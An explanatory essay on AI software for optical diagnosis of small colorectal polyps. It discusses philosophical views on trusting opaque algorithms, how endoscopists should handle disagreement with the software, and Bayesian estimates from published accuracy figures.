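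Tundra Space's *Assistance for Optical Diagnosis of Neoplasia Using Artificial Intelligence (FAIR Study)* gives planned dates of September to December 2025, but ClinicalTrials.Veeva lists the study as not yet enrolling, and no results appear to have been published. The study counts sessile serrated lesions as neoplastic, but the AI system GI Genius generally does not, so the researchers could score an endoscopist as wrong for following a label that the system's developers intended.

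Another option is to have the doctor decide without seeing the AI's advice. Berger and colleagues simulated a system in which a person and the AI decide independently, and a second person settles any disagreement without seeing the advice. This system was 4.45 percentage points more accurate on average than giving one person the advice. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of cases where it was right, about twice the rate at which advised people accepted correct advice. But they rejected its wrong answers only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for advised people. The system was still more accurate because the AI was right much more often than it was wrong.

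This requires a second opinion in 22 to 49% of cases, depending on the task. Few endoscopy units could call in another endoscopist that often, but a laboratory test can settle a disagreement about a removed polyp. Oleksiw, Djinbachian and von Renteln (2025), in *Implementation Strategies to Optimize Diagnostic Accuracy of Computer-Assisted Optical Polyp Diagnosis*, propose skipping the laboratory test only when the software and the endoscopist agree.

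Doctors might also get better at judging advice if they learned whether it had been right. In a pooled analysis, people working with AI did no better on average than the better of the two alone. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that this result reflects too little attention to human learning. The endoscopists in Reverberi and colleagues' experiment never found out which labels were wrong. In ordinary practice, they could compare the labels with laboratory reports, but only for polyps they had sent for testing.

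## Does a good record justify trust in software no one can explain?

A good record can justify an endoscopist in believing the software's label if the record comes from similar polyps, patients and users. Philosophers who defend this view argue that nobody has to understand the software's calculation, just as doctors prescribed aspirin for decades without knowing how it worked. Critics reply that a doctor must also recognise patients who don't fit the statistics and give patients reasons for decisions, and that an unexplained label helps with neither. The defenders' view is harder to apply to colonoscopy because the same product can have an excellent record in one clinic and a poor one in another.

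The dispute arises because the software is opaque, meaning that no one can follow or check the steps it takes from image to label. An engineer could print out all the numbers in a characterisation network and still be unable to explain why one polyp scored 0.8 and another 0.3.

### Trust and reliance

Ferrario and Loi, in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (2022), define trust as reliance with little or no monitoring. An endoscopist who reads the software's label for each polyp, inspects the surface herself and sends doubtful cases to the laboratory relies on the software but trusts it only a little. She trusts it a great deal if she leaves a polyp in place because of the label, without checking the polyp herself.

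A doctor can trust software with or without good grounds for thinking it reliable, which gives four cases:

| | Checks little | Checks a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Has good grounds | Trained doctor who has used the software often and knows its typical errors | Careful doctor who finds it useful but expects to catch some errors |
| Has no good grounds | Enthusiast who goes by colleagues' praise or a pleasant display | Newcomer who has never used it |

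Only the trained doctor has justified trust. Ferrario and Loi add that her belief must result from the software's actual reliability, and that she must check less because of that belief. An endoscopist with excellent evidence doesn't meet the second condition if she stops checking only because the clinic is running late, since she would have stopped checking a bad product too.

The leave-in-place strategy depends on trust in this sense. It saves work because no laboratory checks the polyp afterwards, so somebody has to trust a diagnosis from the endoscopist, the software or both together.

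### The case for a good record

In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) developed computational reliabilism to explain why scientists can be justified in believing the results of computer simulations that nobody can check step by step. They adapted an older theory, associated with the philosopher Alvin Goldman, that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. For example, people can justifiably believe what they see without knowing how vision works.

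*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) applied the theory to medical AI. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) sets out the theory's current form, in which a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. A reliable algorithm has a tendency to give true outputs most of the time, not merely a good past score, so software that labelled 20 polyps correctly by luck would not count.

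Nobody can observe a tendency directly, so Durán describes three kinds of evidence for it, which he calls reliability indicators:

- Technical performance covers error rates, tests against known cases, the handling of data and how well the software copes with new conditions. Comparisons of polyp labels with histology belong here.
- Scientific practice concerns whether the software's categories fit established knowledge and whether people with the right expertise helped to build it.
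- Social assessment includes replication, criticism and acceptance by the relevant experts.

Durán includes the second and third kinds because accuracy can mislead. His main example is a network that two computer scientists, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, trained in 2016 to sort ID photos into criminals and non-criminals. It scored 0.954 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Durán argues that the network's output cannot justify believing that a person is a criminal, because criminality depends on laws and social circumstances that the network does not use.

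Polyp software does better on this test, since a polyp's surface carries information about its type. But GI Genius's "non-adenoma" class includes sessile serrated lesions (SSLs), so a good record for that label is stronger evidence that a polyp is not an adenoma than that it is safe to leave.

Durán acknowledges that no indicator guarantees reliability and that he has no complete method for weighing indicators that conflict. This is a serious gap for a hospital choosing a product. Suppose one product has higher accuracy in its manufacturer's study, and another has lower accuracy that three independent teams have confirmed. Both facts are relevant under his theory, but it doesn't settle which product deserves more trust.

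*In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) attributes another objection to the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who argues that glaring mistakes count against an algorithm's reliability however rare they are. One product might mislabel five polyps in 100, all of them ambiguous, while another mislabels only three, one of which is an obvious cancer. The second has the better record, but many endoscopists would reasonably trust it less, because that mistake suggests it is not responding to the features that matter. A count of errors should therefore come with a description of the worst ones.

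### From believing a label to acting on it

Durán and Jongsma argue that justified belief in a reliable result is necessary for acting on it but not sufficient. In their example, an algorithm detects a raised risk of a dangerous infection in a premature baby. Doctors who all accept the prediction and put safety first can still disagree about treatment. Some would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects and the baby may never develop the infection.

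The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022) suggests two readings of the concession. Acting may require stronger evidence than believing, or it may require that the software meet ethical conditions besides reliability. The baby example raises a different issue, because the doctors disagree about which harm to risk, and greater accuracy would only partly settle that disagreement.

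Small polyps raise the same issue. Two endoscopists might agree that a "non-adenoma" label is 95% likely to be correct, yet one could reasonably leave the polyp in a frail 82-year-old while the other removes a similar one from a 50-year-old who would worry about it for years.

### The comparison with unexplained drugs

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London made an influential argument for judging medical AI by its accuracy. Funer (2022), who disagrees with much of it, summarises it in *The Deception of Certainty*. London points out that doctors used aspirin for many years with only a rudimentary idea of how it worked, and that they still can't fully explain how lithium treats bipolar disorder. Some treatments with a convincing theory behind them turned out not to work. London concludes that careful testing is a better guide than explanation, and that hospitals should concentrate on testing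 the software's accuracy.

The comparison with lithium shows that medicine has never required an explanation for everything it uses. But lithium was tested in trials that measured what happened to patients. Most of the evidence for characterisation software comes from studies that compare its labels with histology, and the one randomised trial of leaving polyps in place didn't follow patients to see whether they developed cancer.

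A lithium tablet also contains the same substance in every hospital, whereas a polyp label depends on the camera, the light and how steadily the endoscopist holds the polyp in view. An update can change the software too. London answers the complaint that the software is opaque, but each product still needs its own evidence.

London also compares the software with the doctor's mind, which is often just as inaccessible to other people. Funer replies that a patient can at least ask a doctor for reasons, test whether they make sense and seek another opinion. This difference is real but easy to overrate. Endoscopists in the Barrett's video trial often couldn't explain why they had rejected correct advice, and a doctor who does give a reason may have based the decision on something else.

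### What understanding could add

Funer's own argument starts from what he calls an epistemic gap between statistics and the individual patient. A study describes groups, and any one patient may be an exception. Doctors narrow the gap by using background knowledge to judge which findings apply to the patient. He argues that they can't do this with a result if they can't examine how it was produced.

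An endoscopist who knows that CAD EYE's training did not specifically cover ulcerative colitis has a good reason to disregard its label when a patient has that disease. She needs to know what the training data included, but she doesn't need to follow the calculation, and the same is true of many other exceptions. Funer's argument therefore supports requiring clear documentation of the software's limits at least as strongly as it supports requiring software whose calculations people can trace.

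Sometimes, though, users have to see how a model uses a particular fact. Durán describes a model that predicted risk for patients with pneumonia and rated those with asthma as low-risk. The prediction was statistically accurate, but doctors had wrongly assumed that the model compared patients who received the same care. The records reflected the different care given to patients with asthma. If a hospital had used the prediction to treat these patients less urgently, it could have removed the care that kept their risk low. Further tests on the same records would not have revealed the flaw, because the prediction matched the records.

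Polyp software is less exposed to this problem while polyps go to the laboratory, since histology doesn't depend on how doctors treated the patient. The risk grows once endoscopists start leaving polyps in place, because the laboratory would then receive mainly the polyps that somebody found suspicious. A hospital that tested or retrained its software on those alone would learn nothing about mistakes among the rest.

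Funer is also concerned about the conversation with the patient. Doctor and patient are supposed to reach decisions together, and he argues that the doctor's advice deserves the patient's trust because the doctor can give reasons for it. A doctor who only passes on an opaque recommendation has no more expertise about it than the patient.

Durán and Jongsma answer that the doctor has to explain the options and their consequences, not the algorithm. This seems right for a small polyp. An endoscopist could tell a patient that the polyp looks harmless, that about one such judgement in 20 at this clinic is wrong, that even a missed adenoma of this size rarely becomes cancer, and that removal is possible if the patient prefers it. The patient can make a good decision on that basis. But the endoscopist has to learn those facts elsewhere, because the label doesn't include them.

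The two sides disagree less here than their general statements suggest. Funer accepts opaque software for decisions that are medical "in the narrow sense" and require little weighing of values, but he asks for more insight as the consequences for the patient's life grow. Predicting the type of a 4 mm polyp is probably narrow enough, while recommending an operation for a large growth would not be.

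### Interpretable models and added explanations

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin goes further than Funer. According to Durán and Jongsma, she thinks medicine and other sensitive fields should exclude black-box algorithms and use interpretable ones. An interpretable model, such as a short decision tree, is simple enough for a person to follow. It differs from an opaque model whose results are explained afterwards, for example by a heat map of the parts of an image that most affected the result.

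Durán and Jongsma's main argument against transparency is that added explanations usually come from a second program, which the doctor understands no better than the first. A heat map may look convincing while leaving out something that affected the label. To rely on it, the doctor needs evidence that the second program is reliable, which is the same problem the first program posed.

This argument doesn't apply to Rudin's proposal, because an interpretable model needs no second program. Against her proposal, Durán and Jongsma say only that making models interpretable might defeat the purpose of using AI. That is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between tasks. GI Genius's characterisation network works from more than 260,000 pixels, and no one could follow a rule that used each of them. De Carvalho and colleagues' network grades a polyp's visible features separately. It is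 a compromise, because an endoscopist can check the grades but not the calculation behind them.

Durán and Jongsma are also inconsistent about transparency, writing first that it is not always necessary and later that it is necessary but not sufficient for reliability. Ferrario and Loi notice this and think the first claim fits the theory better. If tests can establish that software is reliable, an explanation is at most one more piece of evidence.

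Even a heat map that accurately shows which areas influenced the software may be less informative than it looks. Suppose, using invented numbers, that software labels 1,000 polyps "harmless" and 900 of the labels are correct. The highlighted area lies on the polyp for 95% of the correct labels and 80% of the wrong ones. An endoscopist who sees the highlight on the polyp can raise her confidence in the label only from 90% to 91%, since 855 of those 935 labels are correct. If the highlight lies elsewhere, her confidence should fall to 69%, since only 45 of those 65 labels are correct. The map is therefore useful as a warning, but more than nine times out of ten it will show the highlight on the polyp, which should reassure her very little.

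Ferrario and Loi describe a case in which an explanation is useful. A dermatologist disagrees with software about a skin lesion, checks the explanation, and keeps his own diagnosis because the pixels that mattered most lie far from the lesion. Checking the explanation is a form of monitoring, so on their definition it can't increase his trust in the software. But by checking, which he does because he doesn't trust the software completely, he could make himself and the software more reliable as a pair, and patients could then have better grounds for trusting the pair.

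Ferrario and Loi reached this conclusion by reasoning and call for experiments to test it. The results so far, such as those of Berger and colleagues, are discouraging. Ferrario and Loi also suggest that explanations could substitute for data on how well clinicians and software perform together, which are hard to collect. But in colonoscopy, researchers have already measured endoscopists' accuracy when using the software, so a hospital can look at those results directly.

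### Reliable on which patients?

Every polyp belongs to many groups. The same polyp may count as diminutive, as diminutive and in the rectum, as flat, as found in a patient with colitis, and as found in a particular hospital. The software can have a different error rate in each group. If its reliability justifies believing the label, somebody has to decide which group's error rate counts. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and it affects every theory that bases justification on reliable processes.

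GI Genius's "non-adenoma" labels for diminutive rectosigmoid polyps were correct about 98% of the time in the Italian study with two monitors and 74% of the time in Lagström and colleagues' Danish study. An Italian and a Danish endoscopist could see the same label on polyps that look the same, but only the Italian would have good grounds for believing it, and the Danish endoscopist could not tell from the screen that the label was less reliable in her setting.

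CAD EYE's accuracy also differed between the two trials reported in *Artificial intelligence in the surgical management for colorectal cancer*. Accuracy can vary within a single patient too. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* notes that characterisation software does worse in the upper part of the colon, where SSLs are concentrated.

Durán accepts that an algorithm may be only locally reliable. His example is Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. He describes it as successful in the United States, although he cites reports that IBM exaggerated its abilities. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors. A mismatch doesn't prove the software was wrong, because the doctors might have been mistaken. The polyp studies are stronger evidence of local reliability, since they compare labels with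 histology.

But it is unclear how local the evidence has to be. Durán borrows the philosopher William Alston's formula that a reliable instrument gives good results "over an appropriate range of cases", which doesn't define "appropriate". A sensible working rule would be to use evidence from the narrowest group that the endoscopist can recognise during the procedure and for which there are enough data.

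The two halves of that rule are in tension. Suppose a clinic compares 150 "harmless" labels on rectosigmoid polyps with histology and finds 143 correct, or 95%. The confidence interval starts just above 90%, so the clinic has fair evidence that it meets the American threshold. If only 15 of those polyps were flat and 14 of them were labeled correctly, the interval for flat polyps would run from 68% to almost 100%, so the clinic would know very little about the group that worries it most.

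Knowing how the software works can help when there are too few cases to judge its accuracy. An endoscopist who knows that the developers put SSLs in the "non-adenoma" class can see that the clinic's overall figure is a poor guide to flat polyps without needing results from hundreds of them. This is a better argument for understanding the software than a general discomfort with black boxes, because it identifies what the endoscopist needs to understand, which is why a good record might not extend to the polyp in front of her.

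### Must the doctor hold the evidence?

Taken literally, Durán's definition is too lenient. If the software happens to be reliable in a clinic, an endoscopist who has never looked at the evidence is as justified in following it as a colleague who has. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, point out that Durán and Formanek also required people to have reasons for thinking the process reliable. This requirement leaves open who must have the reasons and how good they must be, and Schmidt and Blatt propose three changes to the theory.

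They first argue that reliability belongs to the person and the software together, because the doctor's belief results from both. In their example, a robot's display reads "door, 100%". A novice concludes that there is certainly a door, while someone who knows the system's limits is more cautious. Similarly, an endoscopist who takes "non-adenoma" to mean "harmless" will form more false beliefs than one who takes it to mean "either hyperplastic or an SSL", even though the software makes no more errors. Durán has since written that the process includes the setting in which people use an algorithm, but Schmidt and Blatt object that he doesn't work out the consequences.

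The second change is to require more than being right "most of the time", which is too weak a standard for medicine. In the Danish study, GI Genius labelled most diminutive rectosigmoid polyps correctly, yet its agreement with histology beyond chance was only 0.30, where 1 is perfect. Schmidt and Blatt argue that the required success rate should rise with the moral stakes. They give the example of a man who assumes that his bank will open on Saturday. His memory of past Saturdays may be enough for him to know that it will open if a mistake would cost him a small fine, but he ought to check the opening hours if a mistake would be disastrous.

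Some philosophers deny that stakes affect what a person knows, and say they affect only what the person should do. An endoscopist can ignore that dispute, because both views require stronger evidence for a riskier decision. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ESGE), for example, already asks for higher sensitivity for leaving a polyp in place than for discarding a removed one.

The last change concerns who must hold the evidence. Few users can assess software themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt would let them depend on certifying institutions, which test it against recognised standards under the scrutiny of other experts. Clinicians already depend on others in this way. An endoscopist, for example, acts on a pathologist's report without examining the slide or testing the laboratory's stains.

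Certifiers still need some transparency. Schmidt and Blatt want developers to give certifiers a "construction model", which lists the main components and design choices, the problems the developers foresee and what they have done about them. If it showed that SSLs counted as non-adenomas, a certifier would know to test the software on SSLs separately. This requirement is much weaker than Rudin's, because the document wouldn't let anyone trace how the software reached a particular label.

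Endoscopists' dependence on institutions is limited because a certificate supports only the uses it covers. A certificate based on tests with expert endoscopists in a clinic with few adenomas gives little support to a trainee in a clinic with many. The endoscopist must therefore still know personally what the certifier tested, on whom, and whether the certificate covers this polyp. Schmidt and Blatt also want certification to cover users' training, which would help with this.

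At present, the institutions give endoscopists little basis for relying on the label. NICE and the Asia-Pacific panel both advise against it, so an endoscopist who deferred to either would not rely on the label.

### What each view requires before a polyp stays in place

Suppose an endoscopist finds a 4 mm polyp in the rectum of a patient with no other bowel disease, and the software labels it "non-adenoma". She has no firm opinion of her own, so if she leaves the polyp in place, she is relying on the software.

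| View | What she needs before leaving it |
|---|---|
| Durán | Evidence that the software is reliable on polyps like this one, including independent studies and categories that make medical sense |
| Durán and Jongsma | The same evidence, and a judgement that leaving the polyp suits this patient |
| Funer | Enough knowledge to judge whether the result applies to this patient and to discuss it; more insight if the decision were weightier |
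| Rudin | A model whose reasoning a person can follow; otherwise, a laboratory test |
| Schmidt and Blatt | Evidence about endoscopists like her using the software, at a standard that fits the risk, from her own checks or a certifier's |

On all of these views, she should send the polyp to the laboratory in the Danish clinics, because the label is wrong too often. In a clinic that has checked several hundred labels and found 97% of them correct, everyone except Rudin could allow her to leave it, if she has ruled out the features of an SSL and the patient agrees. The philosophical disagreement matters in practice mainly in the second clinic, and even there a heat map would add little to the clinic's own count of correct labels.

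## What should a doctor do when the software disagrees?

An endoscopist who disagrees with the software about a small polyp should usually remove it and send it to the laboratory. Removal is safe, the test is cheap, and the disagreement is a sign that her diagnosis may be wrong. She can reasonably leave the polyp if the chance that it is precancerous is still low after taking the software's label into account. In much of medicine the choice is harder, because no later test will show which answer was right.

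In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) sort earlier advice into three approaches: deferring to the software, overruling it, and asking a second doctor. They try each one on an invented patient, a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding in the gut. An imaginary program recommends a full dose of blood thinners. The doctor sees that the patient is stable and knows the patient fears another bleed, so she would rather monitor the clot without drugs. Guidelines leave the decision to the doctor.

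### Deferring to the software

According to Pozzi and colleagues, Bjerring and Busch argued in 2021 that a doctor who takes her duty to the evidence seriously will defer to a system that is more accurate than she is. Bjerring and Busch worry that this could make medicine less centred on the patient. They also allow that practical know-how may sometimes excuse a doctor for departing from the software, but she has to make that case.

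Grote and Berens (2020) imagine a dermatologist and an algorithm that reach different diagnoses of the same skin lesion with similar confidence. They consider it reasonable for the dermatologist to defer to the algorithm, because it has probably learned from the opinions of several experts. The case for deferring to polyp software is stronger, since its training labels come from the laboratory rather than from other endoscopists.

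*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) examines a stricter view called AI preemptionism. It holds that the verdict of an epistemic authority, a source much better placed than you to know the answer, replaces your own reasons rather than adding to them. An endoscopist who sees the label "adenoma" would stop counting the polyp's harmless appearance as evidence against that diagnosis. The argument is that if the software is right more often than she is, mixing in her own judgement can only lower her accuracy.

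That is true only if she can't tell when she is likely to be right. Suppose the software is right in 70 of 100 disagreements, but 10 of the disagreements involve polyps from patients with a disease its training didn't cover, and she is right about 8 of those. If she keeps her own diagnosis for these 10 and defers to the software on the rest, she gets 76 right instead of 70.

Lange rejects preemptionism for three reasons, and thinks each applies more strongly to AI than to human experts. First, an authority may have overlooked something the user knows, and an impressive record can lead users to assume that the system has already taken everything into account. Second, users can get stuck trusting a bad source, because software shows few of the signs of an unreliable expert, such as hesitation or muddled reasoning. Third, a doctor who discards her own reasons gets only an output to replace them.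 The point about hesitation applies less to GI Genius, which can switch labels or display "no prediction".

Lange would have doctors treat the output as one reason among others. They should defer by default to a system with a proven advantage, but reconsider in four situations, which are easy to recognise in colonoscopy:

- The case lies outside the domain in which researchers have validated the software, such as a polyp in a patient with ulcerative colitis.
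- There is evidence of bias or repeated errors, such as the many false "adenoma" labels in Denmark.
- An equally reliable person or system disagrees with the software.
- The doctor has reasons of her own that the software probably didn't consider.

The last situation arises with almost every polyp, because GI Genius does not use the polyp's location in the bowel. Lange's default would therefore seldom apply. The endoscopist would usually have to weigh the label against what she knows, and Lange's conditions cover when to do this but not how.

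The software must also have a proven advantage, and the evidence from Montreal is mixed. *Computer-Assisted Versus Unassisted Optical Diagnosis of Colorectal Polyps* found that the software alone missed more adenomas in routine practice than unaided endoscopists did. In the randomised trial that MDedge reported, however, the software alone did at least as well as assisted endoscopists. A hospital therefore can't base a policy of deferring to the software on general claims that AI outperforms doctors.

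### Keeping the last word

Many official documents give the doctor the final decision. Pozzi and colleagues cite the EU's AI Act, World Health Organization guidance and American Medical Association principles, all of which call for people to be able to override the software. Pozzi and colleagues object that such documents don't explain when a doctor should do so. A doctor who simply dislikes algorithms could override a good system and still comply.

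Pozzi and colleagues illustrate the danger of overruling software with a 2015 accident at the Alton Towers theme park in England. Staff overruled a rollercoaster's computerised safety system, and five people were seriously injured. Pozzi and colleagues acknowledge that there is little documentation of similar harm from overruling medical AI, though researchers have hardly looked for it.

Polyp studies offer some evidence on how well doctors judge when to overrule the software. A Montreal analysis, *Artificial Intelligence and Endoscopist Diagnostic Agreement as a Framework* (2025), includes 444 diminutive polyps that endoscopists diagnosed after seeing the software's label. They rejected the label for 123 polyps, and their own diagnosis matched histology for only 35% of those. The software wasn't necessarily right about the other 65%, because endoscopists sometimes diagnosed a sessile serrated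 lesion (SSL), a label the software couldn't give, and both answers could then be wrong.

This can be true even though endoscopists who saw the label in routine practice recognised more adenomas than the software did. Endoscopists who call many doubtful polyps adenomas will catch more of the real ones but be wrong about many others. Overruling the software to call a polyp an adenoma is fairly safe for the patient, even when it lowers accuracy.

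A more philosophical argument for giving doctors the last word is that medical AI is a tool and cannot be an authority. On this view, medicine looks for causes while AI finds only statistical patterns, so its output should remain subordinate to medical judgement. The argument is somewhat persuasive for treatment, where a doctor needs to know what a drug will do to this patient, but less so for polyps, because the endoscopist is also recognising a pattern on a surface. A tool's reading can also deserve more weight than its user's impression. If a child's forehead feels cool to a parent but a good thermometer reads 39°C, the parent should believe the thermometer.

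### Asking a second doctor

Kempt and Nagel (2022), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, propose a "rule of disagreement". Another doctor must give an opinion if the software's output contradicts the first doctor's initial diagnosis, but nobody has to do anything more if it matches.

Kempt and Nagel argue that when two doctors disagree, each can explain how she weighed the evidence, and either may persuade the other. Software doesn't respond to a doctor's reasons, so she has to justify accepting or rejecting a result that she can neither question nor explain. They doubt that added explanations would solve this, because the doctor has to use her own assumptions to interpret them.

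They compare the software to a colleague with an excellent record who disagrees with a doctor's diagnosis and dies before the two can discuss it. They think the doctor could not simply adopt the colleague's diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer take responsibility for it. That seems too strong, because the colleague's note is still good evidence, and the doctor could adopt its conclusion and take responsibility for it herself.

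Kempt and Nagel admit that their rule gives up some of the time AI could save and makes sense only where a second doctor is available. Pozzi and colleagues add that the delay could harm the patient with the lung clot, and that the second doctor might recommend yet another treatment.

They also object that the rule provides no check when the doctor and the software agree. Both may be wrong, and the doctor will then be more confident in her mistake, which Rosenbacke and colleagues call "false confirmation". For example, when the Montreal endoscopists accepted the software's label for a polyp, about 18% of the shared diagnoses were wrong.

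### Finding the source of the disagreement

Pozzi and colleagues think that all three approaches wrongly assume a disagreement must be settled by treating either the doctor or the software as the authority. They would first ask what caused the disagreement. The table applies their scheme to polyps.

| Source of disagreement | Example | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Different evidence | The endoscopist knows that the polyp is in the rectum, but the software uses only a cropped picture | Combine the label with the missing facts |
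| Different weight on the same evidence | A faint surface pattern produces an "adenoma" label, but the endoscopist considers it unimportant | Look again, closer or in blue light, and test the polyp if doubt remains |
| Different view of risks and values | The developer chose a low threshold to avoid missing adenomas, but the patient is frail and unlikely to benefit from removal | Decide by what matters to this patient |

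A label depends partly on the threshold the developer chose. This point, in the last row, is easy to overlook because a label looks like a statement of fact. The endoscopist and the software might both put the chance of an adenoma at 35% and still give different answers, because the software displays "adenoma" at 30% and the endoscopist uses a higher threshold.

The scheme is harder to use during a procedure, because the doctor can't tell from a bare label which kind of disagreement it has caused. Pozzi and colleagues also advise against any standard protocol. They suggest that the doctor in their example might settle on a short course of blood thinners, partway between the two recommendations. This is a good outcome only if a short course is itself a good treatment. For a small polyp, a protocol is more reasonable than they allow, because a laboratory can check the polyp's type.

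### How much should one label change her mind?

Philosophers have proposed several rules for disagreements between people. On the "equal weight" view, two equally competent doctors who put the chance of a disease at 30% and 70% should both move to 50%. On the "steadfast" view, each may keep her original opinion. Mishra, in *Black-box AI in Medicine*, finds neither very useful for disagreements between a doctor and software. The equal weight view is designed for equals. Also, if the doctor and the software answer yes and no without giving probabilities, she should suspend judgement under this view, which doesn't help her decide what to do.

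Bayes' rule is more practical, because it takes account of how accurate the software is. Let p be the endoscopist's estimate, before she sees the label, of the chance that the polyp is an adenoma. After the label "adenoma", the chance becomes:

sensitivity × p ÷ [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

Suppose the doctor estimates a 30% chance that a polyp is an adenoma. Of 1,000 polyps she would rate this way, 300 are adenomas and 700 are not. GI Genius had a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 33% in Denmark. At those figures, it labels 279 of the adenomas "adenoma", along with 469 of the other polyps. Since 279 of these 748 labels are correct, an "adenoma" label raises the chance from 30% to just 37%.

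Lagström and colleagues also cite the 2022 test of GI Genius, in which sensitivity was 82% and specificity 93.2%. With those figures, the software labels 246 of the adenomas and about 48 of the other polyps "adenoma", so the chance that a polyp with that label is an adenoma rises to 84%. The table gives other starting points.

| Her estimate | Software's label | Chance of adenoma, Danish figures | Chance of adenoma, 2022 figures |
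|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Adenoma | 7% | 39% |
| 30% | Adenoma | 37% | 84% |
| 30% | Non-adenoma | 8% | 8% |
| 70% | Non-adenoma | 33% | 31% |

In Denmark, the software's "adenoma" label carries little information, because the software also gave it to two-thirds of the polyps that were not adenomas. But its "non-adenoma" label is about as informative there as in the 2022 test. A Danish endoscopist therefore has good reason to pay more attention to a "non-adenoma" label on a polyp she suspects is an adenoma than to an "adenoma" label on one she doesn't. The Danish figures are uncertain, however, because they rest on only 31 "non-adenoma" labels.

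Mishra objects that this calculation ignores the doctor's own accuracy, since a weak doctor and an excellent one who both start at 30% will finish at the same figure. But this is a problem only if their estimates are badly calibrated. If 30% of the polyps that each doctor rates at 30% are adenomas, the estimate means the same from both. The excellent doctor gives such uncertain estimates less often.

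The calculation goes wrong if polyps that a doctor gives a 30% chance of being adenomas turn out to be adenomas half the time, so she should compare her estimates with histology before relying on the calculation. If she records only yes-or-no diagnoses, she could start from the share of adenomas among similar polyps at her clinic and treat her own diagnosis as another test, with its own sensitivity and specificity.

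### When both make the same mistakes

Using Bayes' rule this way assumes that the software is as accurate on polyps that puzzle the endoscopist as it is on others. This is doubtful, because she and the software both rely on how the polyp's surface looks. An adenoma that looks harmless to her may also resemble the harmless polyps in the software's training data.

Suppose the software catches only half of the adenomas among the polyps she rates at 30%, instead of the 82% in the 2022 test, while its specificity stays the same. An "adenoma" label then raises the chance of an adenoma to 76% instead of 84%. The effect on a "non-adenoma" label is more worrying, because the software now gives that label to 150 of the 300 adenomas instead of 54. The label therefore lowers the chance only to 19%, instead of 8%.

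Shared mistakes don't always make a label less informative. Mishra describes a model that is right whenever the doctor is right, and in some cases where she is wrong. It makes only mistakes that she makes too, so whenever they disagree, the model is correct and she should defer completely. She should defer less to a model that is more accurate overall than this one but fails on some cases that she gets right.

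Sensitivity and specificity can't distinguish between the two models. Mishra therefore wants developers to report how often the software was right when it disagreed with doctors. Researchers could measure this without having doctors use the software, by recording the doctor's and the software's answers for each case and comparing them with the true diagnosis.

### Remove, leave or test?

The decision depends on both the probability that the polyp is an adenoma and the harms of the two possible mistakes, which differ. Let L be the harm of leaving an adenoma in place, beyond that of removing it, and R the harm of removing a harmless polyp. If the probability of an adenoma is p, leaving the polyp has an expected harm of p × L and removing it has an expected harm of (1 − p) × R. Leaving it is better when p is below R ÷ (R + L).

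If leaving an adenoma is nine times as bad as removing a harmless polyp, the endoscopist should leave a polyp only when the chance that it is an adenoma is below 10%. If it is 19 times as bad, the limit is 5%. The American requirement of a 90% negative predictive value (NPV) would match the 10% limit if a clinic applied it to each polyp. But an NPV is an average, so a clinic can meet the requirement while leaving some polyps that carry a higher risk.

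With a limit of 10%, many disagreements don't change the decision. An endoscopist who puts the chance of an adenoma at 30% should remove the polyp anyway, and an "adenoma" label only gives her another reason. If she puts it at 70%, a "non-adenoma" label lowers the chance to about a third, still far above the limit.

The label matters most for a polyp she was about to leave. If she puts the chance of an adenoma at 5%, an "adenoma" label raises it to 7% on the Danish figures, so she can still leave the polyp. On the 2022 figures it rises to 39%, and she should remove it. A "non-adenoma" label can also change her decision about a polyp she rates at 30%, by lowering the chance to 8%. But if she and the software tend to miss the same adenomas, the true figure could be 19%, and leaving the polyp would be a mistake.

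If she would want an SSL removed, p should be the chance that the polyp is an adenoma or an SSL. A "non-adenoma" label from GI Genius gives her no reason to stop suspecting an SSL.

The limit also depends on the patient, who may fear cancer more than a small procedure, or the reverse. Pozzi and Jongsma ask in *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine* whether doctors should tell patients when they disagree with the software. If the endoscopist will remove and test the polyp anyway, the patient loses little by not hearing about the disagreement. If the endoscopist wants to leave a polyp that the software has labelled "adenoma", the patient has a much stronger claim to know, because the patient bears the risk.

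After removing the polyp, the endoscopist still has to choose whether to have it tested. The laboratory fee in England is about £38. Suppose that a wrong label costs an average of £380 through badly timed colonoscopies, an invented figure. The test is then worth paying for whenever the chance of a wrong label is above 10%, as it nearly always is after a disagreement. If the chance of an adenoma is 37%, recording the polyp as harmless would be wrong 37% of the time. If the chance is 84%, recording it as an adenoma would be wrong 16% of the time. Outside the rectosigmoid, the endoscopist removes the polyp whatever its type, so the label affects only the choice of whether to test it.

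### Skipping the laboratory only after agreement

The Montreal researchers turned this reasoning into a rule. The endoscopist's diagnosis replaces the laboratory test only if it matches the software's label, and otherwise the polyp goes to a pathologist. The rule resembles Kempt and Nagel's rule of disagreement, with the pathologist giving the second opinion. There is no hurry, and the pathologist has better evidence than a second endoscopist would.

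The researchers applied the rule to existing records of diminutive polyps. Endoscopists and the software agreed on 321 of 444 polyps (72.3%), so the clinic could have skipped the test for those. The comparison group was 366 polyps that endoscopists had diagnosed without software.

| | Polyps on which both agreed | Polyps diagnosed without software |
|---|---|---|
| Adenomas recognised | 93.4% | 83.8% |
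| All diagnoses correct | 82.2% | 74.8% |

An earlier version of the analysis, by Oleksiw and colleagues, gave similar results, with agreement on 74.3% of polyps and accuracy of 82.8% against 76.7%.

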